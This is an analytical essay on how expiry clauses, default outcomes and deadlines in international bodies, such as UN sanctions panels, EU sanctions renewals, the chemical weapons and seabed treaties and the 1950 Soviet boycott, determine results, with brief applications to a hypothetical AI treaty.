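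No expert served on the panel during that year. Secretary-General António Guterres proposed members, but appointments required consensus, as Nichols (2026) reported in *Russia, China end mandate for independent monitoring of UN sanctions on Iran*. The mandate had a fixed end date that applied whether or not any experts served.

On 9 September 2026 the IAEA's board voted to refer Iran to the Security Council for breaking its nuclear obligations. The next day Russia and China opposed an attempt to reactivate the UN's Iran sanctions committee, according to Massoud's *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee* (2026).

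On 17 September the United States asked the Council to extend the panel for another year. Eleven members voted in favour, Russia and China vetoed the draft, and Pakistan and Somalia abstained. The American deputy ambassador, Jennifer Locetta, said that Russia and China wanted to suppress reporting on "their own activities in support of rogue regimes" (Associated Press, *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring*, 2026). Russia's ambassador, Vassily Nebenzia, replied that snapback had been illegal and the panel therefore had no legal basis.

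The vetoes did not affect the sanctions. Britain's ambassador, Sarah MacIntosh, told the General Assembly that the sanctions remained binding on every member state, although the panel would no longer operate (*UK Says UN Sanctions on Iran Remain in Force*, a report from 1 October 2026).

Snapback could restore a legal obligation without a majority, but the bodies that applied it still needed members' votes or agreement. Russia and China could not stop the obligation from returning in 2025, but in 2026 they could block those bodies just by withholding their agreement. Similarly, if a halt finding took effect by default but the inspectors at data centres needed a new mandate every year, a state could veto the mandate without having to overturn the finding.

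Governments that accept the restored sanctions can still apply them through their own laws, and the EU reinstated its measures against Iran on 29 September 2025. The committee's absence matters most in countries that do not want to enforce the sanctions, because nobody with the Council's authority now reports on what they do.

After the vetoes, the United States planned to focus on getting a chair appointed and updating the sanctions list, according to Anadolu's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session* (2026). On 1 October it was also pushing for a new multinational body outside the Council to monitor the sanctions, according to Massoud's *US pushes for new UN multilateral body to monitor Iran sanctions* (2026).

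### Why an end date favours whoever wants the measure to end

When sanctions have no end date, the permanent members that want to keep them have the advantage. The Council imposed sanctions on Iraq in August 1990 without a time limit. As the sanctions caused increasing hardship for civilians, France and Russia pressed for relief, but the United States and the United Kingdom could veto any resolution to lift them. Partly because of that experience, the Council began to set time limits. In May 2000 it imposed a 12-month arms embargo on Ethiopia and Eritrea, which lapsed the following year.

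A time limit on a Security Council measure favors members that want the measure to end. Each renewal needs nine votes and no veto, so a single permanent member can end the measure by voting against renewal.

| Measure | Vote on renewal | For | Against | Abstaining | End of measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arms embargo on Iran | 14 August 2020 | 2 | 2 | 11 | 18 October 2020 |
| Sanctions on Mali, with their expert panel | 30 August 2023 | 13 | 1 | 1 | 31 August 2023 |
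| Expert panel on North Korea | 28 March 2024 | 13 | 1 | 1 | 30 April 2024 |
| Expert panel on Iran | 17 September 2026 | 11 | 2 | 2 | 26 September 2026 |

The arms embargo on Iran would have ended even without a veto because the proposal to extend it received only two votes. The other three proposed renewals had clear majorities. Russia cast the only vote against renewal for Mali and North Korea, and China abstained both times.

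The sanctions on North Korea involve both defaults, because they have no end date but the mandate of the panel that monitored them did. China and Russia circulated drafts to ease the sanctions in 2019 and 2021 but never put them to a vote, and the United States could have vetoed them. Before the panel's renewal in 2024, Russia asked for the sanctions themselves to become renewable each year, which would have allowed it to end them with a single veto. The other members did not agree. Russia then vetoed the renewal of the panel, which had been investigating reports that North Korea was supplying Russia with weapons.

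Eleven governments, including the United States, South Korea and Japan, founded the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team in October 2024 to replace the North Korea panel. The team published its first report, on military cooperation between North Korea and Russia, in May 2025. No veto can end the team, but it has no mandate from the UN Security Council, and neither China nor Russia belongs to it. The Associated Press mentioned a similar team as a possible successor to the Iran panel.

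A time limit can still be useful because it makes members review a measure and prevents the trap Scharpf described, in which one government keeps an outdated policy in force. A limit is riskier on a monitoring body than on the rule it monitors. A government that breaks the rule has a reason to want the monitoring to stop, and it can end the monitoring without arguing that the rule is wrong. Drafters of emergency powers face the same choice about what should lapse. Scher and colleagues, for example, include a 30-day emergency rule in their draft AI treaty.

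### The EU's six-monthly renewals

The EU imposed its main economic sanctions on Russia in July 2014, after Russia annexed Crimea and backed separatists in eastern Ukraine. Since 2015 the member states have usually renewed them for six months at a time, with deadlines at the end of January and July. A separate list of people and organisations subject to asset freezes and travel bans comes up for renewal in March and September. Both renewals require unanimity, so any of the 27 governments can end the measures by vetoing their renewal, as Russia did with the North Korea panel.

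Hungary twice came close to blocking the renewal of EU sanctions on Russia in 2025. It withheld its agreement to renew the economic sanctions until 27 January, four days before they were due to expire, and relented after the European Commission issued a statement on energy security. In March it demanded that the EU remove several names from the list of sanctioned people. The governments agreed to drop four people, including the businessman Viatcheslav Moshe Kantor and Russia's sports minister, and renewed the rest of the list on 14 March, one day before it was due to expire.

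Even so, the EU renewed its economic sanctions every time up to the end of 2025. Hungary had more to lose from a final refusal to renew them than Russia has from a refusal in the Security Council. It depended on the other member states for money and for support on other matters, and they would have blamed it alone if the sanctions had collapsed. The expiry clause did give Hungary regular chances to win concessions.

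### A different legal basis for the frozen assets

The small risk that EU sanctions would expire became a serious problem in 2025, when the Commission proposed a large loan to Ukraine backed by frozen Russian assets. Since 2022 the EU had immobilised about €210 billion belonging to Russia's central bank, most of it held at Euroclear, a securities depository in Brussels. If one government refused to renew the sanctions after the loan was made, Russia could reclaim its money while Ukraine still had the loan. Belgium feared it would have to cover much of the loss.

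On 12 December 2025 the Council of the European Union adopted a regulation that bans transferring the assets back to Russia. It relied on Article 122 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which allows measures "appropriate to the economic situation" and requires only a qualified majority. Hungary and Slovakia opposed the regulation but could not block it. Hungary also could not block the Council's use of a written procedure.

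After this change, the central bank's money stays frozen by default. Under the six-monthly renewals, one government could have released it by blocking a renewal. The new regulation has no fixed end date and ties the end of the freeze to conditions such as the end of Russia's war. A government that wants to release the money earlier now needs a majority to change the law.

Hungary's prime minister, Viktor Orbán, called the move unlawful. His objection has some force, because the EU treaties require unanimity for sanctions policy and the regulation protects a freeze that began as a sanction. The regulation's supporters answered that it serves an economic purpose, because returning such a sum would help Russia continue a war that was already damaging Europe's economy. Whether the regulation is lawful depends on how broadly one reads Article 122, which mentions problems such as energy shortages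 but does not limit the Council to them.

Belgium, Bulgaria, Italy and Malta voted for the regulation but made clear that this did not mean they agreed to use the money. A week later EU leaders set aside the loan based on the assets and agreed to borrow €90 billion for Ukraine on the financial markets. The central bank's assets stayed frozen under the new regulation, but every government still had to agree twice a year to renew the trade restrictions and the list of sanctioned people.

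## Fixed deadlines and the bodies that decide when they pass

An expiry clause sets both a deadline and its consequence, which is that the measure ends. Other deadlines don't always have a clear consequence. The Chemical Weapons Convention set a date by which governments had to finish destroying their stockpiles, but no specific consequence for missing it. The treaty rules on seabed mining include a two-year deadline with a vague consequence, which governments still interpret differently. In the EU, when a committee of member states cannot agree on a measure, the decision often passes to a second body, the European Commission, which is then called the fallback decider.

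### Chemical weapons that outlasted their deadline

Countries that owned chemical weapons when the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect on 29 April 1997 had ten years to destroy them. A government that expected to need longer had to request an extension by April 2006. The conference of all member states then decided whether to grant it, on the advice of the OPCW's Executive Council. Any extension had to be as short as possible and could not run beyond 29 April 2012.

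Albania missed its 2007 deadline for destroying its chemical weapons. It notified the OPCW's Executive Council two days before the deadline and never formally asked for an extension. *The OPCW's Arrangements for Missed Destruction Deadlines Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2014) mentions a burnt-out incinerator as the reported cause and notes that Albania finished in July 2007. South Korea and India obtained extensions and met the new deadlines.

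Libya, Russia and the United States all had the latest deadline allowed, and all three notified the OPCW that they would miss it. The OPCW reported that by the end of 2011 Libya had destroyed 54% of its most dangerous category of weapons, Russia 60% and the United States 90%. Russia had declared about 40,000 tons, so about 16,000 tons remained. CBW Events, a project that chronicles chemical and biological weapons diplomacy, reported that most governments blamed the delays on technical and economic problems rather than unwillingness to disarm.

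Under the convention, the conference can respond to violations by suspending a member's rights, recommending collective measures or referring a grave case to the United Nations. The Executive Council did not consider these powers a workable response. Suspending Russia's vote would not have destroyed any weapons, and the inspectors needed the cooperation of the governments that were late.

On 1 December 2011, five months before the deadline, the conference instead adopted a special arrangement based on its general authority to oversee the convention. Members approved it by 101 votes to 1, with Iran against, as Arms Control Today's *OPCW Prepares for More Libya Inspections* reported. The text, OPCW's *Final Extended Deadline of 29 April 2012* (2011), set out what would follow:

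1. The Executive Council would meet immediately after the deadline, and the Director-General would report whether each country had met it and how much remained.
2. Each late country would submit a detailed plan with its own completion date and finish "in the shortest time possible".
3. It would then report on its progress at every regular council session and every annual conference, and the Director-General would report separately from the inspectors' findings.
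4. It would invite the Director-General and a council delegation to visit its destruction sites. Visits to Russia and the United States would alternate, and Libya would receive one every two years.

The decision noted that any delay would have reasons "unrelated to the commitment of these States Parties" to disarm, and it did not declare anyone in violation. Iran objected in particular to the open-ended time frame. It wanted the conference to recognise the delay as non-compliance, report it to the United Nations and set a short final time limit.

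Russia chose December 2015 as its new date and finished in September 2017. The United States chose September 2023 and finished that July, more than 11 years after a deadline that the convention did not allow anyone to extend. Iran had been right about the time frame. But the late countries destroyed their declared stocks, and the reporting let other governments follow their progress.

The arrangement suited countries that wanted to disarm but were slow to do it. Inspectors could also count the weapons destroyed, so a false progress report would have been hard to sustain. This does not show that extra reports and visits would persuade a deliberately stalling government to act.

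### Nauru's request for mining rules

Under the 1994 United Nations agreement on seabed mining, a state whose company intends to apply for a mining contract can ask the International Seabed Authority to complete its mining regulations within two years. If the Authority's council misses that deadline and an application is pending, then on paper it "shall none the less consider and provisionally approve" the company's plan.

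Nauru, a Pacific island state, made such a request on 25 June 2021 on behalf of Nauru Ocean Resources, a subsidiary of the Canadian firm The Metals Company. The request took effect on 9 July 2021, so the two years ended on 9 July 2023, and the council had not finished the regulations by then.

The dispute over the consequence of missing the deadline had begun before then. In the clause, "shall" and "approve" suggest that the council must approve a plan, but it would make little sense to "consider" a plan that it could not reject. The International Seabed Authority's *Co-Facilitators' Briefing Note to the Council* (2023) summarised the governments' positions that March. Most accepted that approval was not automatic, and they broadly agreed that a provisional approval would not itself be a mining contract. One delegation replied that without at least a provisional contract, the company would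 be left in a "regulatory vacuum" and the clause would have no meaning.

At the end of March 2023, the council of the International Seabed Authority (2023) adopted some of these points of agreement. It accepted that it must consider an application but kept the power to decide whether to approve it. It did not settle whether it could postpone the matter.

Governments that favoured postponement argued that the council could not meet its duty to protect the marine environment without environmental rules and adequate scientific knowledge. Their opponents pointed out that the clause applies precisely when there are no rules. They called it a "circuit breaker" for a deadlocked council, in the words of the International Seabed Authority's *Co-Facilitators’ Second Briefing Note to the Council* (2023), and said that postponing applications until the rules existed would defeat its purpose.

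The opponents have the better reading of the clause on its own, because it provides for a decision without finished rules and does not mention postponement. Other parts of the agreement weaken their case. One paragraph lets the council defer a decision while consensus seems possible. Another lets the council extend the normal 60-day period for deciding on a plan recommended by the experts of the Legal and Technical Commission, and sets no limit on the extension.

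The reversed vote protects only the plans that the experts recommend, so some governments proposed instructing the experts to withhold any recommendation until the regulations were ready. The council could then make refusal the default instead of approval, without formally rejecting any application.

A few governments argued that the wording of the deadline offered another way around it. The clause applies if the council has not completed the "elaboration" of the regulations, while the preceding paragraph refers to their "adoption". These governments said the council could finish drafting the regulations, declare their elaboration complete and put off adopting them, so that the clause would never take effect. Other governments answered that the agreement uses the two words interchangeably.

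Twelve days after the deadline, the council of the International Seabed Authority (2023) repeated that commercial mining should not take place without regulations. It said that if an application arrived, it would discuss again at its next meeting what the missed deadline meant under the clause, before the experts finished their review.

### The seabed rules in 2026

The council later aimed to adopt the regulations by 2025. A 2024 study called that target unrealistic, according to Down To Earth's *Controversial deep sea mining negotiations showed progress*. In 2025 The Metals Company dropped its plan to apply to the Authority in June and turned to the United States, which is not a member and has its own seabed mining law. The Authority maintains that Washington has no power to issue such permits, according to Scoop's *Nauru, Metals Company revise deep sea mining agreement*.

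The regulations were still unfinished in 2026. The International Seabed Authority's *Statement of the President on the work of the Council* (2026) shows that in March delegates still disagreed about whether the rules should cover all seabed minerals or only polymetallic nodules, which are metal-rich lumps on the ocean floor. In July the council postponed further negotiations until March 2027, according to Mongabay's *UN regulator delays deep sea mining rules but extends criticized exploration contract* (2026). By July, 46 countries supported a moratorium or a precautionary pause, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–31 July 2026* (2026).

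The same July session gave Nauru's company five more years to explore. The 1994 agreement is much more precise about such extensions than about the two-year rule. The council must extend an exploration contract if the company has made good-faith efforts but could not prepare for mining for reasons beyond its control, or if economic conditions do not justify mining. The experts of the International Seabed Authority (2026) concluded that the company met the good-faith test. Greenpeace criticised the extension because an American affiliate was seeking permits outside the Authority for many of the same areas.

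The Metals Company said on 9 November that it expected a US decision on its seabed mining permit by mid-December, according to Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026). If it gets the permit, mining in international waters could begin without the International Seabed Authority's approval.

The vague clause has never been tested on an actual mining application, because none was pending when the two years ended and Nauru's company has not submitted one since. Nauru's request made governments negotiate more often but did not produce regulations. The vagueness probably helped opponents of mining more than supporters, because an applicant could not be sure that investing in an application would bring approval, while the council could keep negotiating with little to lose. A rejected applicant can use the treaty's dispute procedures,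 but the agreement does not mention an applicant whose plan the council keeps postponing.

### When an EU committee gives no opinion

Passing an undecided question to another body avoids some of these arguments, provided that the new body differs from the old one. NATO's move to a different committee in 2003 worked because France had no seat on it. Under the UN's Uniting for Peace procedure, the question goes to the General Assembly, where no state has a veto. In the EU's system, it ends up with the Commission, which can act without the support of a majority of governments.

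EU laws often leave detailed decisions to the Commission, such as whether to approve a pesticide. Before it acts, it must usually consult a committee of officials from the 27 member states. A Commission official chairs the committee but does not vote. Under the "examination procedure" in a 2011 regulation, the committee can support or oppose a draft only by the Council's qualified majority, which requires 15 states with 65% of the EU's population. If neither side reaches that majority, the committee has given no opinion.

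| Result | What the Commission may do |
|---|---|
| Qualified majority in favour | It must adopt the measure |
| Qualified majority against | It may not adopt the measure, but it can amend the draft or appeal |
| No opinion, no exception applies | It may adopt the measure |
| No opinion, an exception applies | It may not adopt the measure yet, but it can amend the draft or appeal |
| No opinion from the appeal committee | It may adopt the measure, apart from certain trade safeguards |

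The exceptions cover taxation, financial services and the protection of human, animal or plant health. They also apply if the underlying law forbids adoption without an opinion, or if at least 14 of the 27 states vote against the draft. For anti-dumping and anti-subsidy duties, a draft that 14 states oppose goes to further consultations and then to the appeal committee.

The appeal committee consists of the same 27 governments, usually represented by more senior officials, and decides by the same majority. The result will be the same unless a government changes its vote. The appeal gives governments time to compromise, after which the choice normally returns to the Commission.

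### Tariffs on Chinese cars and the renewal of glyphosate

In October 2024 the Commission proposed five years of extra duties on electric cars from China, after an investigation found that the Chinese government had subsidised them. By law, the investigation had to end within 13 months, which meant by early November. On 4 October, 10 states voted in favour, 5 voted against and 12 abstained.

The ten supporters had about 46% of the EU's population, too little for a qualified majority. The opponents, led by Germany, needed nine more votes even to send the proposal to the appeal committee. If all 12 abstainers had joined them, the opponents would have had 17 states but 54% of the population, too little to reject the duties outright. On 29 October the Commission adopted duties of up to 35.3%, on top of the ordinary 10% tariff.

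The decision on glyphosate, a widely used weedkiller, went through the longer procedure because it involved the protection of health. Glyphosate's approval was due to expire on 15 December 2023, and the Commission proposed renewing it for ten years. On 13 October, 18 states with 55% of the population voted in favour. Austria, Croatia and Luxembourg voted against, and six abstained, including France and Germany. The renewal would have passed if either France or Germany had voted for it.

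In the appeal committee on 16 November, Italy moved from support to abstention. That left 17 states in favour, with only 42% of the population. Opponents still had only three votes and were even further from a majority. The Commission alone formally took the decision, renewing the approval on 28 November.

### Crops that governments neither approve nor reject

Decisions on genetically modified (GM) crops normally end in deadlock. In 2015 the Commission reported that it had authorised GM food and feed under the current law, which dates from 2003, without a supporting opinion from the member states' committee. On 24 April 2015 it approved ten new GM products for food or feed and renewed approval for seven others after both the ordinary committee and the appeal committee had failed to give an opinion. Between 2014 and 2019, the European Parliament passed 36 resolutions objecting to GM authorisations,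 but they do not bind the Commission.

A body that takes over a stalled decision can also fail to make it. An American seed company applied in 2001 for permission to grow a genetically modified maize called 1507 in the EU. In 2013 the EU's General Court ruled that the Commission had unlawfully failed to move the application forward. When ministers considered the maize in February 2014, 19 of the 28 governments opposed it and five supported it, but the opponents lacked the weighted votes needed to reject it. The decision returned to the Commission, which had still not approved the maize when governments deadlocked over it again in 2017.

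The Commission had good political reasons to hesitate over a crop that most governments opposed. But passing the decision to the Commission only moved the deadlock there, because no rule set the outcome if it did nothing.

### Abstaining to avoid the blame

In 2016 Jean-Claude Juncker, then the Commission's president, complained that governments left it to make unpopular decisions they could not agree on. Critics of the system likewise say that a government that wants farmers to keep using a pesticide can abstain, let the Commission approve it and tell angry voters that Brussels decided.

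Germany's votes on glyphosate show why a minister might prefer this. In November 2017 the agriculture minister, Christian Schmidt, voted for a five-year renewal, which gave it just enough support to pass. The environment minister had opposed it, and Chancellor Angela Merkel publicly rebuked Schmidt for departing from the government's agreed position. In 2023 a different German coalition was also divided, and Germany abstained.

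An abstention can also have other causes. German governments customarily abstain when coalition partners disagree, so a German abstention may mean that the government has not agreed on a position. In 2023, France wanted tighter limits on the use of glyphosate and could support neither the Commission's draft nor an immediate ban. Votes alone don't show whether a government is hiding its preference or has not formed one. In either case, the fallback makes abstaining safer, because someone else will probably decide.

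In February 2017 the Commission proposed to change the appeal procedure. The appeal committee would have counted only votes for and against, provided that a majority of states took part. The Commission would also have published each government's vote and could have called a second meeting of ministers or asked the Council for a non-binding opinion.

Under this rule, the 2023 glyphosate appeal would have ended in a clear approval. The 17 supporters made up 85% of the states that voted yes or no and had 93% of those states' population. The weedkiller would have stayed on the market either way, but the governments would have approved it themselves. For GM maize, where opponents outnumbered supporters, a similar count might have turned a deadlock into a rejection.

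The Parliament adopted amendments to the proposal in December 2020, but the member states never agreed on a common position in the Council, and the reform failed. The reform needed the consent of the governments whose abstentions it was meant to discourage. In October 2015, the Parliament had rejected an earlier proposal to let individual countries restrict GM food and feed by 577 votes to 75.

### What a deadline clause has to settle

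A deadline clause needs a starting event that interested governments cannot delay. Nauru's two years ran from a date that everyone accepted. By contrast, the 60 days for removing a name from the al-Qaida sanctions list begin only when the committee finishes considering the case, so delay in the committee postpones the default outcome. The clause should also cover states that join late. Iraq joined the Chemical Weapons Convention more than ten years after it took effect, and a special rule allowed it a separate timetable. Iraq was therefore not in violation in 2012, although it had not begun destroying its weapons.

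Rules for extending a deadline need to specify acceptable reasons, a maximum length and a last date for requests. The chemical weapons rules had the last two but did not list acceptable reasons in detail. They worked for South Korea and India but failed for Russia and the United States, which had too much work left to finish within the maximum extension. A strict limit helps only if the task can be done in the time allowed or the clause provides for a missed deadline. The seabed council has the opposite problem because it can extend its 60-day deadline with no stated limit.

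When a deadline passes, the consequence should take effect without another vote, and the rule should state it in verbs that do not conflict. "The plan is provisionally approved" or "the plan is rejected" would have left much less to argue about than "consider and provisionally approve". If the decision then passes to another body, that body needs its own deadline and default outcome. Otherwise an application can wait for well over a decade, as the one for maize 1507 did.

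Someone also has to certify that the deadline has passed and the condition has been met. The conference on chemical weapons gave this task to the Director-General, who could rely on inspectors' figures. The seabed agreement assigns it to nobody, so the council that missed the deadline could itself announce that it had completed the "elaboration" of the rules. If a treaty gave a council 30 days to decide whether an AI model had crossed a capability threshold, an official outside the council would have to record on day 31 that the council had not decided. Otherwise, members who benefited from the delay could claim that the council was still considering the question.

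## The Soviet absence from the Security Council in 1950

A government that expects to lose a vote can stay away and hope the others cannot decide without it. The Soviet Union stayed away from the UN Security Council from January to August 1950. While it was away, the Council recommended military help for South Korea against North Korea, a Soviet ally, and no Soviet delegate was there to veto it.

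### The walkout over China's seat

After losing China's civil war in 1949, the Nationalist government retreated to Taiwan but kept China's permanent seat on the UN Security Council. The new communist government in Beijing demanded the seat, and the Soviet Union supported it. By January 1950, five of the Council's 11 members no longer recognised the Nationalists, according to the *Report of the Security Council to the General Assembly* (1950).

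On 10 January the Soviet representative, Yakov Malik, proposed excluding the Nationalist representative, T. F. Tsiang, and demanded an immediate vote. Tsiang, who was the Council's president that month, ruled that the Council would consider the proposal at a later meeting. Members upheld his ruling by 8 votes to 2 with one abstention, and Malik walked out. He returned two days later for the debate. On 13 January the proposal received three of the seven votes it needed, from India, the Soviet Union and Yugoslavia, with six against and two abstentions. Malik announced that the Soviet Union would stay away until Tsiang had gone, and that it would not consider itself bound by anything the Council decided with Tsiang taking part.

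Tsiang kept his seat by default. Under rule 17 of the Council's rules of procedure, a representative whose credentials another member disputes keeps all his rights until the Council decides otherwise, so removing him took seven votes. Only six members, including Tsiang himself, had voted against removing him. If the rule had instead required seven votes to confirm a disputed representative, the same votes would have left China's seat empty.

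The American representative replied the same day that the absence of a permanent member did not reduce the Council's powers. He cited Article 28 of the UN Charter, which requires every Council member to keep a representative at the UN's seat at all times. So the Soviet Union knew the American view more than five months before the Korean War. The United Nations' *Meetings conducted by the Security Council in 1950* shows that the Council adopted three resolutions between the walkout and the war, including one on the dispute between India and Pakistan, which passed in March by 8 votes to none with two abstentions.

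### Four resolutions on Korea

On 25 June 1950 North Korean forces crossed the 38th parallel into South Korea. The United States asked for an urgent meeting of the Security Council, which met the same day. The Council adopted four resolutions on the war before the Soviet Union returned.

| Resolution | Date | Main content | For | Against | Abstaining or not voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 82 | 25 June | Finds a breach of the peace and calls on North Korea to withdraw | 9 | 0 | Yugoslavia |
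| 83 | 27 June | Recommends that UN members help South Korea repel the attack | 7 | Yugoslavia | Egypt, India |
| 84 | 7 July | Recommends a joint command under the United States and lets it use the UN flag | 7 | 0 | Egypt, India, Yugoslavia |
| 85 | 31 July | Arranges relief for Korean civilians | 9 | 0 | One member |

Resolutions 83 and 84 each received exactly the seven votes they needed. The Egyptian and Indian representatives did not take part in the 27 June vote because they had no instructions from their governments. Egypt explained three days later that it would have abstained, while India accepted the resolution.

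Malik had two days after the first vote to come back and veto the second resolution. A veto would have denied the campaign the Council's backing and, later, the UN flag, but it probably would not have kept the United States out of the war, because President Truman had ordered American air and naval forces to support South Korea before the Council voted on 27 June.

Malik returned on 1 August to preside over the Council, as it was the Soviet Union's turn. Tsiang was still in his seat, so the boycott had not achieved its stated aim. Malik ruled that Tsiang could not take part in meetings, but members rejected the ruling by 8 votes to 3, according to a United Nations summary of the Council's business.

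The Soviet Union then went back to voting. On 6 September it vetoed a draft on Korea that had nine votes in favour, and on 12 September it vetoed another about the alleged bombing of Chinese territory. On 30 November, after Chinese troops had entered the war, it vetoed a further draft on Korea, which also had nine votes in favour.

### The argument over "concurring votes"

Under Article 27 of the Charter as it stood in 1950, a decision on anything but procedure needed seven votes, including "the concurring votes of the permanent members". The Soviet government set out its objection in a message to the UN Secretary-General on 29 June:

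1. A decision on an important matter needs the concurring votes of all five permanent members.
2. A member that is absent casts no vote and so does not concur.
3. The Soviet Union was absent, and so was China, because Tsiang did not represent it.
4. The resolution therefore had no legal force.

The Soviet Union also argued that resolution 83 had only six valid votes, since one of the seven was Tsiang's. *Abstention and Absence of a Permanent Member* (Liang, 1950) records that Poland therefore called the text "a non-binding opinion of six members". The same complaint applied to resolution 84 but could not have defeated resolution 82, which would still have had eight votes without Tsiang's. It was also weaker than the complaint about the Soviet absence, because the Council had already voted on Tsiang's seat in January and let him keep it.

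The members that defended the resolutions reasoned differently:

1. Permanent members had often abstained, and the Council had treated the resolutions as valid.
2. "The concurring votes of the permanent members" therefore means the votes of those that take part in the voting.
3. Article 28 obliges every member to be represented at all times, so that the Council can work continuously.
4. A permanent member that stays away is in the same position as one that abstains, and cannot block a decision by neglecting its duty to attend.

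Their first premise was strong. The United Nations' *Article 27*, an official study of how the Council had applied the article, counted 64 apparently substantive decisions between 1946 and 1954 on which at least one permanent member abstained. All five permanent members had accepted the practice. McDougal and Gardner (1951), in *The Veto and the Charter*, put the number before the Soviet walkout at about 40, nearly four fifths of the Council's substantive decisions. If the Charter required all five to vote in favour, most of the Council's substantive decisions up to then were void, including some that the Soviet Union had allowed to pass by abstaining.

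The second premise is less secure. The English text of the Charter omits the word "all", but several other language versions include it. At the San Francisco conference in 1945, where governments finished drafting the Charter, El Salvador asked whether an abstention would count as a veto and received no answer. Liang cited an unofficial report that the great powers had privately agreed that it would. McDougal and Gardner dismissed a report of such an understanding as uncorroborated. But in *The Effect of Abstention From Voting*, a US State Department memorandum from April 1946, Cohen conceded that some informal committee discussion at San Francisco had suggested that an abstention would count as a veto, though nobody told the conference. The drafters may well have intended a stricter rule than the one the Council later followed.

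### Does the step from abstention to absence hold?

A government that accepts abstentions can still deny that absence has the same effect. The law professor Leo Gross did so in a 1951 article, and McDougal and Gardner wrote theirs in reply. Gross saw a permanent member's abstention as tacit consent, because the member is present and could veto the proposal but chooses to let it pass. Nobody could read Malik's absence as consent, since he had announced in advance that his government would reject whatever the Council decided.

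If abstention counts as concurrence only because it signals consent, Gross is right and the argument does not extend to absence. The defenders of the resolutions needed another reason to treat absence like abstention, and they found it in Article 27, which they read as counting only the permanent members that vote. If so, it does not matter why the others did not vote. But on that reading, the Council could take away a permanent member's veto by meeting before its delegate had time to arrive.

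Cohen had offered a better reason four years before the Korean War. He argued that a permanent member has a right to register its disagreement but gives up that right if it deliberately fails to use it, so to keep its veto it has to attend and vote against. By this reasoning, Malik's absence was not a veto, because he was free to attend, but a permanent member whose delegate had been kept away by others would not lose its veto. Cohen also pointed out that members could leave the UN. If absence counted as a veto, the departure of a permanent member would close down the Council, and nobody at San Francisco had suggested that it would.

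Gross objected that a Soviet breach of the duty to attend did not entitle the other members to breach the voting rule. The Charter sets no penalty for absence, but on Cohen's account the absent member is not being punished, because it still has a veto and does not use it. The Soviet Union's conduct after August supports Cohen. It sat with Tsiang and vetoed drafts while still disputing his right to be there, which it could have done in June.

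Neither side had a strong precedent. When the Soviet delegate left during a dispute over Iran in 1946, the Council carried on, but members could justify its decisions as procedural and therefore not subject to a veto. *Australian Delegation United Nations to Evatt*, a cable to the Australian foreign minister, reports that one delegate reserved his position on whether the Council could decide a matter of substance without a permanent member. In 1948 the Council's president ruled that an absent member counted as abstaining, but that member was Ukraine, which held an elected seat and had no veto.

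A closer parallel came from the League of Nations, the UN's predecessor. Expelling a member required the agreement of all the other states represented on the League's Council. When the League expelled the Soviet Union in 1939, four Council members abstained and two were absent, and McDougal and Gardner noted that not even the Soviet Union challenged the result. Gross had questioned that vote too, in 1945.

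McDougal and Gardner were advocates, and they wrote that the free world had "too much at stake to permit any doubts" about the Korean campaign. Those stakes gave them a reason to want an answer, but don't show that the answer is correct. Cohen's argument is harder to dismiss as an excuse for Korea because he made it in 1946, though the United States already had an interest in getting around a Soviet walkout by then. On balance, the step holds for a member that stays away by choice.

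No court ruled on the Korean resolutions. Their standing depended in practice on how many governments accepted them, as in the later disputes over snapback. McDougal and Gardner counted 53 in support. The figure is generous, because Syria and Lebanon, for example, took note only of the first resolution and promised not to help any aggressor. Resolution 83 was also easier for governments to accept because it recommended help rather than ordering anyone to send troops.

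### What the Namibia opinion settled

The International Court of Justice considered abstention in 1971, in a case about Namibia. South Africa had governed the territory under a League of Nations mandate and stayed on after the UN ended the mandate. In 1970 the Security Council asked the Court what legal consequences South Africa's continued presence had for other states. South Africa argued that the request was invalid because two permanent members had abstained from the vote on it.

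The International Court of Justice's *Advisory Opinion of 21 June 1971* rejected this. The Court found that presidents and members of the Council had "consistently and uniformly" treated voluntary abstention as no bar to a resolution, and that UN members had generally accepted the practice. It continued after 1965, when an amendment to Article 27 raised the required votes from seven to nine as the Council grew to 15 members.

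The opinion does not mention absence, and its reasons have different implications for it. The Court observed that abstaining does not signal an objection, which is close to Gross's view and would not cover a boycott in protest. It also said that a permanent member that wants to stop a resolution need only vote against it. This is Cohen's point, and it applies to deliberate absence as well as abstention. The Court relied on long and uniform practice, but no such practice exists for absence. The Council has had little occasion to develop one because no permanent member has repeated a boycott on the scale of 1950.

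The Court also presumes that a resolution is valid if a properly constituted UN body passes it under its own rules and the body's president declares it adopted, so the burden falls on whoever challenges it. This presumption would only partly help the Korean resolutions, because the Soviet Union denied that the Council was properly constituted while Tsiang sat in it.

### Why the empty chair did not stop the vote

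The Security Council has no separate attendance quorum. Members made this point in 1946, when the Soviet delegate walked out over Iran. The Council needs only enough members present to cast the required number of votes in favour, which was seven in 1950 and is nine today.

A permanent member that stays away therefore gives up its veto and affects the count no more than an absent elected member does. Its absence withholds one vote, which can matter when the numbers are close. If any one of the seven supporters of resolution 83 had also been missing on 27 June, the resolution would have failed with six votes. But blocking the Council by absence alone required five members in 1950 and requires seven today.

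If the Charter had required all permanent members to attend before the Council could vote, Malik's absence would have stopped every decision from January to August. Depending on whether a rule counts attendance or votes, staying away can block a decision, forfeit the power to block it, or even help the other side. For example, if a halt finding stands unless nine members of the council of 15 vote to reject it, every opponent of the finding that walks out makes rejection harder.

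The Soviet Union changed its behaviour after its absence from the Security Council in 1950 proved a damaging mistake. Its 1946 walkout over Iran had already shown that the other members would continue without it, but had done it little harm.

### Uniting for Peace

Once the Soviet Union was back and using its veto, the United States and its allies looked for a way to move stalled questions out of the Security Council. On 3 November 1950 the General Assembly adopted resolution 377, known as Uniting for Peace, by 52 votes to 5 with two abstentions. It applies when disagreement among the permanent members keeps the Council from acting on an apparent threat to the peace, breach of the peace or act of aggression. The Assembly can take up the matter at once. If it is not in session, it can meet within 24 hours in an emergency special session, at the request of either a majority of UN members or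 any nine members of the Council (seven in 1950).

The Council's request counts as procedural, so a state that has just vetoed a resolution cannot also veto sending the question to the Assembly.

The Assembly can recommend sanctions and, in response to a breach of the peace or aggression, the use of armed force. Under the Charter, only the Security Council can make such measures binding on all members. The Soviet Union considered the procedure illegal because it bypassed the veto. In a 1962 case about the costs of peacekeeping, the International Court held that the Council's responsibility for peace is primary but not exclusive, which left room for Assembly recommendations.

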